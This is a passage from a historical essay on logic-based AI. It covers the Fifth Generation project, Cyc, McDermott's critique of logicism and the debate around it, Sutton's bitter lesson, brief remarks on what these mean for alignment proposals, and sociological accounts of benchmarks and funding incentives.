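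Ehud Shapiro, who had designed parallel logic languages himself, was less satisfied. In *Report* (1992), he compared the workshop to "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as members of the "Logic Programming Mafia" one after another praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. He conceded that they might be right, since they had not coordinated their talks. Most speakers admired KL1's design and PIMOS but thought the hardware less important in the long term, and some called the investment in it a mistake. The speakers agreed that the software had less influence because it ran only on the project's own machines.

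Shapiro had hoped that by 1992 the project would have proved logic programming superior and that commercial applications would be well under way. Neither had happened. The applications showed that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. The engineers had started on them late, but he thought the artificial setting they worked in mattered more, because applications should come from people who need them.

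That June, the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want its technology. MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to ICOT, the project reached its initial goal and ended successfully in March 1993. Both accounts are defensible, because the engineers built the prototype they had promised, but it did not become a product or a standard way of building computers. ICOT spent the next two years moving KL1 and its main programs to ordinary Unix machines.

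### CycL, microtheories and inference modules

Lenat's team at first stored each concept as a frame, a kind of record with named slots, such as the inputs of a smelting process. Around 1990 they rewrote much of the system in CycL, a language closer to formal logic. Simplified sentences look like this:

| CycL | Reading |
|---|---|
| (isa Socrates Human) | Socrates is a human |
| (genls Human Animal) | Every human is an animal |
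| (implies (isa ?x Human) (mortal ?x)) | If something is a human, it is mortal |

Most of what they entered was less tidy. Lenat (1995) gave the example that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A sentence that relates only John, Mary and a book can state that he gave it to her, but not when. CycL therefore treats the giving as a named object, so people can add the giver, the date, the library where it happened and any other details in separate sentences.

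A CycL sentence can be true without exception or true only by default. Cyc's developers were therefore using nonmonotonic reasoning while logicians were still arguing over its foundations. When Cyc finds arguments for and against a conclusion, it compares them.

They also gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent. Each assertion belongs to a microtheory, a set of assertions that share assumptions about matters such as time, place or point of view. "Socrates is alive" is true in a microtheory about 410 BC and false in one about 1995. Two microtheories can contradict each other without damaging the rest of the knowledge base, and both can inherit assertions from a more general one. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, in a hierarchy that was fifty levels deep in places, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a new fact belonged.

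Reasoning with this knowledge was harder than storing it. CycL is so expressive that no program can derive everything that follows from a set of its sentences, and general theorem provers were too slow even for much of what they could derive. The developers separated the epistemological and heuristic problems that McCarthy and Hayes had distinguished in 1969. People write sentences at an "epistemological level", and Cyc translates them into several forms at a "heuristic level" for specialized inference modules.

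Suppose Cyc has 10,000 kinds of animal in its knowledge base and someone asks whether a mouse can be a moose. Listing every pair of kinds that exclude each other would take up to 50 million sentences. A single rule gives nearly the same result: two kinds exclude each other unless one is known to include the other. A module that handles only exclusions can apply this rule quickly and post its result for other modules to use. When Cyc ran out of time on a question, staff often asked an expert how they would answer it, then added the expert's shortcut as new assertions or a new module.

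Cyc had two such modules in 1986, twenty in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The developers found that the system ran faster without its most general prover, and in 2010 they turned that prover off completely. The modules were a workable answer to Bar-Hillel's objection about finding the relevant facts, but Lenat's team had to build them case by case. Few of them fit McCarthy's hope that a person could improve a program just by telling it things.

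### Lenat's predictions

Lenat often compared the work to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough of it to read ordinary text. Cyc would then learn the rest from books and conversations, and finally from its own experiments. Liu followed these forecasts through four decades of papers, talks and interviews.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode a desk encyclopedia in about a decade | The team changed the target to unstated common sense |
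| 1989–90 | Prime the pump by 1995; by about 2000, nobody would consider owning a computer without Cyc | By 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions, and Lenat expected it to start learning by itself within ten years |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2005 Lenat said that widespread use in software could easily take another two decades |
| 2001 | With help from the public online, 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |
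| 2015–16 | The pump is 95% primed, and Cyc is essentially done | No sign of independent learning by 2025 |

An assertion in Cyc cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. This is weak evidence that the system had begun to teach itself. By the later period, Cyc's staff were mostly adding knowledge for particular customers, and business rules that a company has already written down are much easier to formalize than the difference between peanut butter and tables. A sevenfold drop over decades is also far smaller than one would expect if Cyc had been teaching itself.

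### Customers, critics and Cycorp today

In 1995, as MCC wound down, Lenat moved the project into a private company, Cycorp. About half of its revenue over the following decade came from US government agencies, many of them military or intelligence, and the rest came from companies. The search engine Lycos used Cyc to interpret ambiguous queries until 2001. The drug company Glaxo used it to manage a thesaurus, and Goldman Sachs used it around 2016 to monitor its computer systems. Most of these uses are known only from brief mentions in the press.

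Two applications of Cyc are better documented. From 2004 to 2008, Cycorp ran a Terrorism Knowledge Base with more than 200,000 assertions about over 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Analysts could ask questions in restricted English and see the chain of reasoning behind each answer. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped doctors find patients for studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation.

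Lenat later said that the clinic's system had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If this is right, it is the best evidence that general knowledge entered for no particular purpose can save work on a specific task. However, the 95% figure comes from Cycorp itself, and Liu judges that all the known commercial uses were standard expert-system, data-integration and search work of the kind IBM and Oracle also sold.

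Outsiders could rarely check such claims. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, asked Cyc questions in a short session in 1994, and told Stanford Magazine that its reasoning and knowledge fell short of what had been claimed for it. Copeland called Cyc the toughest test yet of the idea that a machine can represent knowledge as explicit statements. He found its handling of substances, causes, the frame problem and inconsistent beliefs disappointing.

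The most careful assessment of Cyc is *Evaluating CYC* (2016) by Ernest Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning and wanted the project to succeed. He reported that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and he found this opinion common even among specialists in knowledge representation. Researchers who needed facts about the world used almost any other source, including Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Few examples of Cyc's reasoning had been published, and most were simple combinations of categories.

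Davis thought nearly all of Cyc's assertions were probably true, since people had written them by hand, and he did not conclude that the system was useless. But nobody knew how much of common sense the assertions covered, which is difficult to measure because there is no representative sample of common sense to test against. Cyc also had no single task, such as translation, on which it could be scored. Newcomers found it hard to use, so any serious evaluation would have needed months of help from Cycorp's staff. Davis proposed such an evaluation, with outside experts and a published account of what Cyc could and could not do.

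He considered one fact about Cyc certain: its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, because they had "continued to pay the bills for 30 years". Continued payment is better evidence than a grant, but some of the government money was for research, and Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed it in the direction it needed to go. Cycorp had a product that some organizations found worth buying, but it did not have a program that would read and learn for itself, which was the reason for entering the knowledge.

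Cycorp also released a free subset of Cyc, called OpenCyc, in 2001. The last version, from 2012, contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly about which categories include which. The company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and a larger research version in 2019, even though knowledge graphs, which also store many linked facts, had by then become common elsewhere.

After Lenat died in 2023, Wolfram wrote in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he agreed with him that AI needs much built-in knowledge about the world, but thought Cyc had shown the need for frameworks beyond logic. By Liu's account, Cycorp was financially stable in 2025 and had relied entirely on commercial work for its income since 2016. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presents the system as an alternative to machine learning for businesses that have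 little training data or need their software to explain its results.

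## The view that logic was the wrong theory of thinking

Cyc's staff spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge, but the program never began to learn by itself. One explanation for results like this is that logicists had the wrong theory of thinking. If intelligent reasoning is mostly something other than deduction, then giving a program sentences to deduce things from leaves out most of what it needs to reason intelligently, and more money or patience would not have helped.

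The best-known case for this view came from Drew McDermott, a logicist who had helped invent nonmonotonic logic and had published his own logic of time. Reichgelt (1987) listed him with McCarthy and Hayes among researchers who had adopted the logicist position. His paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" appeared in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987 with replies from other researchers, some of whom had read it the year before. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, called it a recantation by a "prominent advocate" and told logicists to pay careful attention. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, was reminded of disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, although he thought McDermott too reasonable to have become an outright enemy of logic.

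### McDermott's argument

McDermott set out the logicist position as a chain of steps, roughly these:

1. An intelligent program needs a lot of knowledge.
2. The program must contain that knowledge in some form.
3. People can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program.
4. They therefore need a notation whose sentences have a definite meaning even when no program is using them.
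5. The only candidate for a theory of such meaning is Alfred Tarski's, from mathematical logic, which explains a sentence by the circumstances that would make it true.
6. Deduction must therefore account for a large part of thinking.

Almost everyone in AI accepted the first step. Hayes had followed the third step in his Naive Physics Manifesto. The plan depends on the last step, though it may look unnecessary.

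One of McDermott's examples was working out whether a paper clip could be used as a key chain, which takes some knowledge of wire, holes and the usual size of keys. Suppose a team writes a thousand axioms about such things before writing a program. Tarski's theory determines only which other sentences must be true if the axioms are, and these are exactly the sentences one can deduce. If the eventual program will mostly deduce, the team can check its axioms on paper by seeing whether the right conclusions follow. If the program will mostly guess, compare cases or choose between plans, that check reveals little about what it will conclude.

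McDermott then argued that very few interesting inferences are deductions. Another of his examples was an empty soda cup. Somebody probably drank the soda, but somebody could have spilled it instead, so the conclusion doesn't follow deductively from the evidence. People also don't usually prove that a plan will work before they act on it. So nobody can test a theory of what people know separately from a theory of how they use it, and writing axioms without a program cannot show that anyone has captured the knowledge the axioms are supposed to express.

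This fits much of the record. Contributors to Hayes's theory would have had no way to test their axioms. Cyc's developers did build software as they went, but they came to rely on specialized inference modules instead of a general theorem prover.

### Inferences that people can turn into deductions

An unsigned note in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), replies that McDermott should have asked whether a program can usefully make an inference by deduction, not whether people make it that way. Someone who has never studied geometry may simply see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but deductive geometry made it possible to prove this. Similarly, nobody could deduce that a program in the language ALGOL tests for prime numbers until researchers had given ALGOL a formal semantics. Each advance took many years of work on foundations, and the note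 predicts that common-sense physics will take as long.

This is a good reply, because the logicists didn't strictly need a theory of human thinking. They needed a program that reached the right conclusions, even if it reasoned in a way no person would. But soda cups lack the exact definitions that triangles and ALGOL statements have. To deduce that somebody drank the soda, a program would need a complete list of the ways a cup can become empty and grounds for ruling out every one except drinking. Such lists have no natural end, as McCarthy and Hayes had found with the phone call.

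*Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1987), whose final version (1991) was the fullest defence of the logicist approach, gives a case where the conversion is easy. A program that already knows all emeralds are the same colour can deduce from one green emerald that they are all green. Without that premise, it would be generalising from a single example. The difficulty is then knowing what premises to write down, and Nilsson admitted that logic offers no special insight into that. He considered this the most important part of AI, and thought that anyone who wanted to give a machine explicit knowledge would face it, with or without logic.

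He also denied that logicists thought all reasoning was deduction. He said they regarded deduction as one important component, and he listed circumscription and generalizing from examples among the useful forms of inference that don't guarantee true conclusions.

McCarthy replied to McDermott point by point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. On the third step, he conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing down what people know apart from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism. He expected people to keep trying logic as long as it was "the only game in town", which he thought it was. In *Logic in AI*, he had written that he would continue even if things were as gloomy as McDermott said, largely because logic was what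 he knew how to do. He wrote that beating the logicists would require a much better method that wasn't just logic in disguise, and he bet that anyone who tried to express general common sense in a communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic.

### Knowledge and its use

Some of the best evidence against writing the knowledge down first was nearly twenty years old by then. In 1969 Cordell Green described QA3, a program that applied a theorem prover to problems stated in the situation calculus. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or writing a program to sort a list, QA3's success depended on how Green phrased the axioms. In *Rigor mortis*, a reply to Nilsson, Birnbaum (1991) concluded from this that logically equivalent sets of axioms can differ greatly in what a program can do with them. The person writing the axioms therefore has to know something about how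 the program will search.

Nilsson accepted that "a price does have to be paid for generality". He expected efficient programs to answer many questions by computing directly on data structures, such as a tree of categories, and to use deduction mainly as a fallback. Birnbaum asked why, in that case, anyone would care about the deductions.

Deduction also gives no guidance about what to infer next. From the sentence that a key is steel, one can validly deduce that it is steel or the moon is cheese, and then keep adding alternatives forever. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Searching Beyond Reason* that logic can show that a line of reasoning leads soundly to a result, but isn't a way of finding that line. Their experience with expert systems had also made them doubt that builders should finish gathering the knowledge before they build the program.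 Experts leave out much that seems obvious to them, and builders discover what is missing by giving the expert an early version of the program and watching where it goes wrong.

One defence McDermott considered was to add a metatheory, a set of further sentences about which inferences to make and when. He objected that there was nothing general to say in such a theory, and that if anything at all could go in it, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". Nilsson disagreed because he thought some knowledge about how to use knowledge was general enough to state in separate sentences. McCarthy expected metatheories to be important but didn't count them as a defence, because the underlying theory also has to be right.

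McDermott seemed to think that giving up deduction left only programming, without any theory to guide it. His former collaborator Jon Doyle thought he had given up too much. *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle 1987) argues that the logicists mistakenly treated reasoning as part of an agent's structure, when it is something the agent does. An agent's inferences therefore depend on its aims as well as its beliefs, and two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose". Doyle treats a default rule as a preference for making a certain assumption. A program can compute with such preferences, even though no program can compute everything that follows in nonmonotonic logic.

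If Doyle was right, designers can still specify a system before they build it, as long as the specification covers its preferences and plans as well as its facts. This limits McDermott's conclusion considerably, because designers can keep the mathematics and give up only the claim that reasoning is deduction. In 1987 this was largely a hope, and Doyle himself thought that most known formal concepts were inadequate for describing minds.

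### Contradictory information

Carl Hewitt of MIT thought McDermott's critique was sound but superficial. McDermott had complained that deduction yields too few conclusions. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) considered inconsistency the deeper problem. His example was whether the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would be safe on 1 July 1987. An engineer can deduce from one set of reasonable assumptions that it will be safe, and from another that it won't.

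In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If two sets of statements that disagree about whether a plant is safe go into the same store, a program can deduce that the plant is safe, that it is unsafe, and anything else. Keeping the sets in separate microtheories, as Cyc's developers did, prevents this, but deduction within either one can't determine which to believe. Hewitt thought organizations settled such questions by debate and negotiation, and that computers would have to take part too.

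Nilsson did not see contradictory theories as a great difficulty, since scientists use them too, such as the wave and particle theories of light. He thought a machine could keep several theories and choose whichever suited the problem. Birnbaum pointed out that choosing a theory to suit a purpose gives up the idea of knowledge that is independent of its use.

At a workshop in 1987, as Birnbaum understood him, McCarthy proposed a more drastic solution, which was to attach an exception to every belief ("unless this case is abnormal"), combine all the microtheories into one consistent theory, and use circumscription to keep the number of exceptions small. But the Yale shooting problem had shown how hard it was to work out what follows from even three or four such sentences, and nobody could expect to do it for a large knowledge base. Birnbaum objected that the people who wrote the knowledge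 base would no longer know what they had told the machine. His objection is hard to answer, because knowing exactly what a system believes was one of the main reasons for using logic.

### Know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized AI since 1965 on more basic grounds than McDermott, who objected to using logic to state knowledge. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that common sense is mainly a kind of know-how, a large set of skills for dealing with people and things, rather than a collection of facts that anyone could state. This know-how also determines what seems relevant at any moment. Spelling all this out in symbols seemed to him "a hopeless task", although he admitted that nobody had proved it impossible.

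His brother Stuart argued from how people learn. Beginners at chess follow explicit rules about features such as the value of the pieces. With experience they start to notice weaknesses that depend on the whole position, and a grandmaster usually just sees the right move. The brothers saw no more reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously than to think that cyclists who learned with training wheels now ride with invisible ones.

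Critics replied that this describes how expertise feels, which may have little to do with the mechanism that produces it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs, wrote that the main evidence for symbolic processing was the lack of any specific alternative. McCarthy made much the same defence with his remark about the only game in town. For years the Dreyfus brothers could offer only a vague suggestion about holograms in the brain. The revival of neural networks in the 1980s gave them a better answer, because a network trained on examples of situations and responses would respond to new situations without anyone writing the rules.

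### Learned knowledge and computation

The computer scientist Rich Sutton reached a similar conclusion without relying on any theory of the mind. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a different approach succeeds by using far more computation for search or learning.

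In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. Sutton attributes these results to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which lets methods that can use more of it overtake those limited by what people have had time to write down.

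Bobrow and Stefik had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in 1987. They recalled that many researchers in the 1970s hoped to discover one exceptionally powerful search method but never found it. Meanwhile, expert systems began to solve difficult problems using specialists' knowledge. The two accounts are compatible if built-in knowledge is most valuable while computation is scarce, as Sutton's argument implies. Lenat's decision to enter knowledge by hand was therefore more reasonable in 1984 than it looks now.

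Sutton's argument also makes Dreyfus's account of human expertise less important. The program that beat Kasparov didn't play the way grandmasters play. Since a method can be a poor account of human thought and still work very well in a machine, the failure of logicism needs a further reason. Sutton's is that hand-written knowledge doesn't grow with computation. His evidence is a set of chosen examples, mostly in areas where results are easy to score, and he made no controlled comparison. He also notes that designers still build some assumptions into neural networks for vision, for example about which changes to an image don't matter.

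Large language models extend this evidence to common sense, the subject that McCarthy and Lenat cared about most. Developers train these models to predict text and then on feedback about their answers. Nobody writes down axioms about stakes, string and soil, yet current models can explain what would happen to the gardener's plant if the stake only rested on the ground. Logic is therefore no longer the only approach available, and the third step in the logicist plan is unnecessary for building a machine with wide everyday knowledge.

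The success of language models doesn't show that the logical approach was impossible, because nobody has given that approach a comparable amount of computation. A model's success at a task doesn't reveal how it reasons, and it may use something like deduction for some problems and not for others. The models are also evidence against part of Dreyfus's view, since they acquired much of their competence from written text, without the bodies and human interests that he thought common sense depended on.

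McCarthy's bet on communicable knowledge also remains partly unsettled. A language model can output knowledge in English, but it stores that knowledge as billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a list of beliefs. McCarthy and Hayes worried in 1969 that designers would not understand a program produced by evolution. Developers of language models accepted a similar loss of understanding to get competent systems, and much alignment research is an attempt to recover some of it.

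### What this means for alignment proposals

*The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the research institute SRI, distinguishes logic as a tool for analysing systems from logic as the way a system itself represents knowledge and reasons. McDermott's argument is about the system's own reasoning, so it is no reason to doubt that people can prove things about a system that reasons in some other way or doesn't reason at all. For example, the seL4 kernel makes no logical deductions about the world, but its developers proved that it meets its specification.

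Most of the critics would have agreed that logic is useful for checking conclusions, even if it is a poor theory of thinking. Hewitt praised deduction within a single microtheory because anyone can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Bobrow and Stefik wanted people to use logic to see the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion, which is much of what a safety proof is for. Birnbaum was more sceptical. Citing a 1979 attack on program verification, he doubted that proving things about AI programs would be any more feasible or useful than for ordinary software. This objection is separate from the one about human thinking. The formally verified operating-system kernel seL4 is evidence against its strongest form, although a kernel is much easier to specify than an AI system.

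The case against logicism applies most directly to proposals to write human values as axioms and have an AI system deduce from them what to do. Such a system would need an enormous amount of background knowledge to apply even a simple rule against causing harm, and its designers would face the kind of contradiction Hewitt described whenever two values conflicted.

In alignment theory, a theorem about an agent that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs may be of little use for understanding a trained network. McDermott's argument doesn't apply to a mathematical account of how training shapes a network's behaviour, because such an account doesn't assume that the network reasons by deduction. The account could still fail for other reasons, for example if rationality has no simple theory.

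These criticisms of logic apply only partly to guaranteed safe AI. McDermott complained that nobody could test axioms without knowing how a program would use them, but here the use is known in advance, because a verifier will deduce things from them. The system being checked can be a neural network. However, someone or something still has to supply the world model and the safety specification. Engineers can write these for a controller whose physics they understand. For a household robot that must not harm anyone, they would have to write down much of what Hayes and Lenat tried to capture.

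Proponents could instead have an AI system learn the world model from data, which would largely avoid Sutton's objection to hand-written knowledge. People would then have to judge whether the learned model was accurate enough to rely on. As with Diablo Canyon, a valid safety proof based on one model does not settle a dispute with someone who has good reasons to prefer a different one.

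## The view that research communities and their incentives decided the outcome

Some sociologists and historians explain the history of logic-based AI by what researchers had to produce to win grants, jobs and the respect of colleagues. On their account, logicists could have successful careers without anyone else adopting their work, until funders began to ask for results that outsiders could measure. This could explain why able researchers worked on logic for thirty years with so few users, and why most of the field left it when it did. Even if logic was the wrong theory of thinking, that doesn't explain either fact.

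### Neats and scruffies

By the 1970s, AI researchers were dividing themselves into "neats", who wanted theories they could prove things about, and "scruffies", who wanted programs that worked, even if they were untidy inside. McDermott credited the terms to Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, in the newsgroup discussion *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996). Another contributor pointed out that Abelson had credited an unnamed colleague, evidently Roger Schank, who worked on programs for understanding language.

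Aaron Sloman, a philosopher working in AI, recalled in the same discussion that Stanford researchers in the 1970s mostly used logic, theorem provers and general-purpose methods. At MIT, people around Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert thought that clean general methods could not work and that a program needed a lot of knowledge specific to its subject. The division was never complete, since Schank, a scruffy, had come from Stanford, and David Marr tried to develop a neat theory of vision at MIT. Nilsson (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, argued for combining the approaches by putting a program's knowledge in declarative sentences with special-purpose procedures attached. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, adds that researchers used the labels "neat" and "scruffy" to claim legitimacy for their own approach and to mark the boundaries of the field.

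According to *Pluralizing Logics*, neats aimed for soundness and completeness. A reasoning method is sound if it derives only conclusions that follow from the premises, and complete if it can derive all of them. A neat could therefore publish a proof that a new logic had these properties, even if no program used it. Scruffies published demonstrations. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language researchers, one recalled the performance metric of those years as "Oh my God it does that?"

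Theorems and demonstrations shared a weakness, which was that the researcher chose the problem. A logician picked the axioms, and a programmer picked a puzzle the program could solve. An outsider couldn't tell from either one whether the method would work on a different problem or was better than a rival. This may explain why the scruffies didn't take over the field when interest in logic declined, as they might have if too much theory had been the only trouble.

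### From unconditional grants to contests

Koch and Peterson (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018.

For AI's first three decades, much of the money came from ARPA, the US defence research agency later renamed DARPA. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programme, believed in funding people instead of projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, worth more than $20 million in 2023. For decades afterwards it gave elite groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. The recipients helped plan the agency's next projects. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, recalled that agency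 staff found the researchers' attempts to justify their work on military grounds so silly that the staff wrote the justifications themselves. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted.

Under these conditions, a logicist at Stanford and a scruffy at MIT both had little reason to care whether a company could use circumscription, and they had no agreed way to settle their differences. McCarthy called for more rigorous evaluation in a 1984 presidential address, but companies were already selling expert systems by promising more than the technology could do. When those sales collapsed, most of the easily obtained funding disappeared.

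In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team would write a program to transcribe recordings it had never heard. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities estimated from recordings to work out the most likely sequence of words. To everyone's surprise, BBN's statistical program won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and BBN's program won decisively.

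Other areas of AI adopted the format, now called a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its parts as a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Benchmarks let researchers compare programs without first agreeing on what intelligence was. Iranmanesh (2026) calls this a pragmatic alternative to the old philosophical debates.

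According to Koch and Peterson, several kinds of machine learning then competed for about 25 years, and people still valued theory and efficiency as well as accuracy. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Publications on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, while publications on the other methods stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing fast. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. When publication depends on beating the best existing score, a researcher's safest choice is to make a small improvement to the method that holds it.

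These paper counts are good evidence about what happened to deep learning's rivals, but they are not evidence about logic, because they begin six years after the first speech contest and cover only machine-learning methods. For the earlier shift, Koch and Peterson rely on archives and participants' memories decades later.

### Citation networks

A separate study, *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), covers the older period by mapping which AI authors are cited together in scientific publications. Two authors are close on the map if many papers cite both. The symbolic researchers McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon appear in one region, and neural network researchers, or connectionists, such as David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton appear in another. The study also shows that symbolic work overtook early neural network research and dominated for decades before connectionist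 work regained the lead.

This fits the idea that each community wrote mainly for itself, but people who work on different problems also tend to cite different papers, whatever their incentives. The map also groups McCarthy, a neat, with Minsky, a scruffy, so it doesn't measure how isolated the logicists were from other symbolic researchers.

### The hardware lottery

Incentives also depend on what researchers are able to try. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. In her main example, neural networks, researchers had the essential algorithms by 1989. But training a network consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they fetched data through a single channel to memory. Chips designed for video-game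 graphics could do many such multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify images of cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

This explains convincingly why neural networks took so long to succeed, but it accounts less well for logicism's limited influence. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog, both of which handle logical expressions well, and Hooker thinks symbolic AI owed some of its long popularity to this. Several special-purpose machines of the 1980s, including those of the Fifth Generation project, were built for these languages. For much of the period, then, logic had more suitable languages and machines than neural networks did, yet it still attracted few users outside the field.

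Hardware later put logic at a disadvantage. Graphics chips work best when they apply the same simple operation to a lot of data, whereas a proof search branches unpredictably. Hooker describes a similar problem with capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips tuned for standard neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that research also influences hardware, because manufacturers design chips for the methods researchers already use. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

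### Agre's account from inside the field

Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, thought AI researchers had made it almost impossible for themselves to learn from outside critics. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) describes how they gave ordinary words technical definitions but kept using the ordinary meanings too. They defined a plan, for example, as a data structure that a program builds and then executes, but they also called any order in a person's behaviour planning. If a critic said that people don't get through the day by executing plans, researchers heard the absurd claim that behaviour has no order at all.

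AI researchers usually replied that the critic should build a program that solved problems better. According to Agre, neats and scruffies agreed on this, although Hayes, who wanted to postpone programming until his axioms were nearly complete, was surely an exception. Agre objected that to build such a program, critics had to state their disagreement in the terms they were disputing. At first he himself could read philosophy only as a description of some mechanism, and it seemed either vague or mystical until he stopped translating it into mechanisms.

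Agre eventually helped to build a program, Pengi, which he presented with David Chapman, who wrote most of it. Pengi played a video game by deciding what to do from moment to moment instead of following a plan, and it was intended as an argument against planning. Many people cited the paper, and Agre suspected that one reason was the US military's new interest in battlefield robots. Researchers were soon discussing the idea as "reactive planning" and treating it as a contribution to planning research.

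Agre was one dissident writing about his own career, mostly at the scruffiest of the large laboratories, so his account can't establish how Stanford's logicists treated their critics. He also conceded that his colleagues were partly right to call his programs less new than he believed. Pengi still had an overhead view of its whole world, as conventional programs did. Demanding a working alternative also has some merit, because it keeps a field from chasing every vague complaint. But it means researchers may not take a sound objection seriously until someone has a rival program, which took decades for neural networks. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes Agre's remedy as treating AI partly as a mathematical kind of philosophy, in which researchers should examine the history of their metaphors and assumptions.

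### Why outsiders can use a score

Suppose a telephone company in 1988 wants a program to recognise spoken numbers. One paper reports that a new logic gives the intuitive answer to the Yale shooting problem and proves a theorem about its minimal models. Another reports that a program correctly transcribed nine words in ten from recordings it had never processed. The company's engineers can see that this program beats theirs without understanding how it works. To evaluate the logic, they would have to learn it, write axioms for their problem, and find out whether any program could reason with those axioms quickly enough. They will probably never try, so the logicians won't learn what made it unsuitable for the company.

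Only other logicians can still judge the logic, and they reward better theorems. The work can therefore improve steadily by the field's own standards while almost nobody outside the field uses it, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The best evidence for this mechanism is that scores have helped methods many researchers looked down on. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a similar stigma around deep learning and thinks that without ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to accept it.

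A grand formal framework is hard to score because its scope is broad. A benchmark needs a bounded task, and a theory of all common-sense reasoning doesn't have one. Davis noticed the same problem with Cyc.

### Objections, and how to tell cause from effect

A high score can be misleading. The speech contests scored systems on correct words, regardless of whether their mistakes changed the meaning of a sentence. *Position* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods often depends on the choice of test set, and that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the claimed improvements. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, find that people often build the datasets through arbitrary processes and that the datasets don't fully represent the tasks they stand for. These are good reasons to distrust leaderboards, but they don't count against the claim that leaderboards steered the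 field. If a method can win without being better, the choice of test matters even more.

Logic researchers ran their own competitions for theorem provers and other solvers, which is harder to reconcile with the sociological view because it shows that work in logic could be scored. But these contests tested techniques on bounded problems, and a good result was little evidence of whether logic could serve as a framework for all of intelligence.

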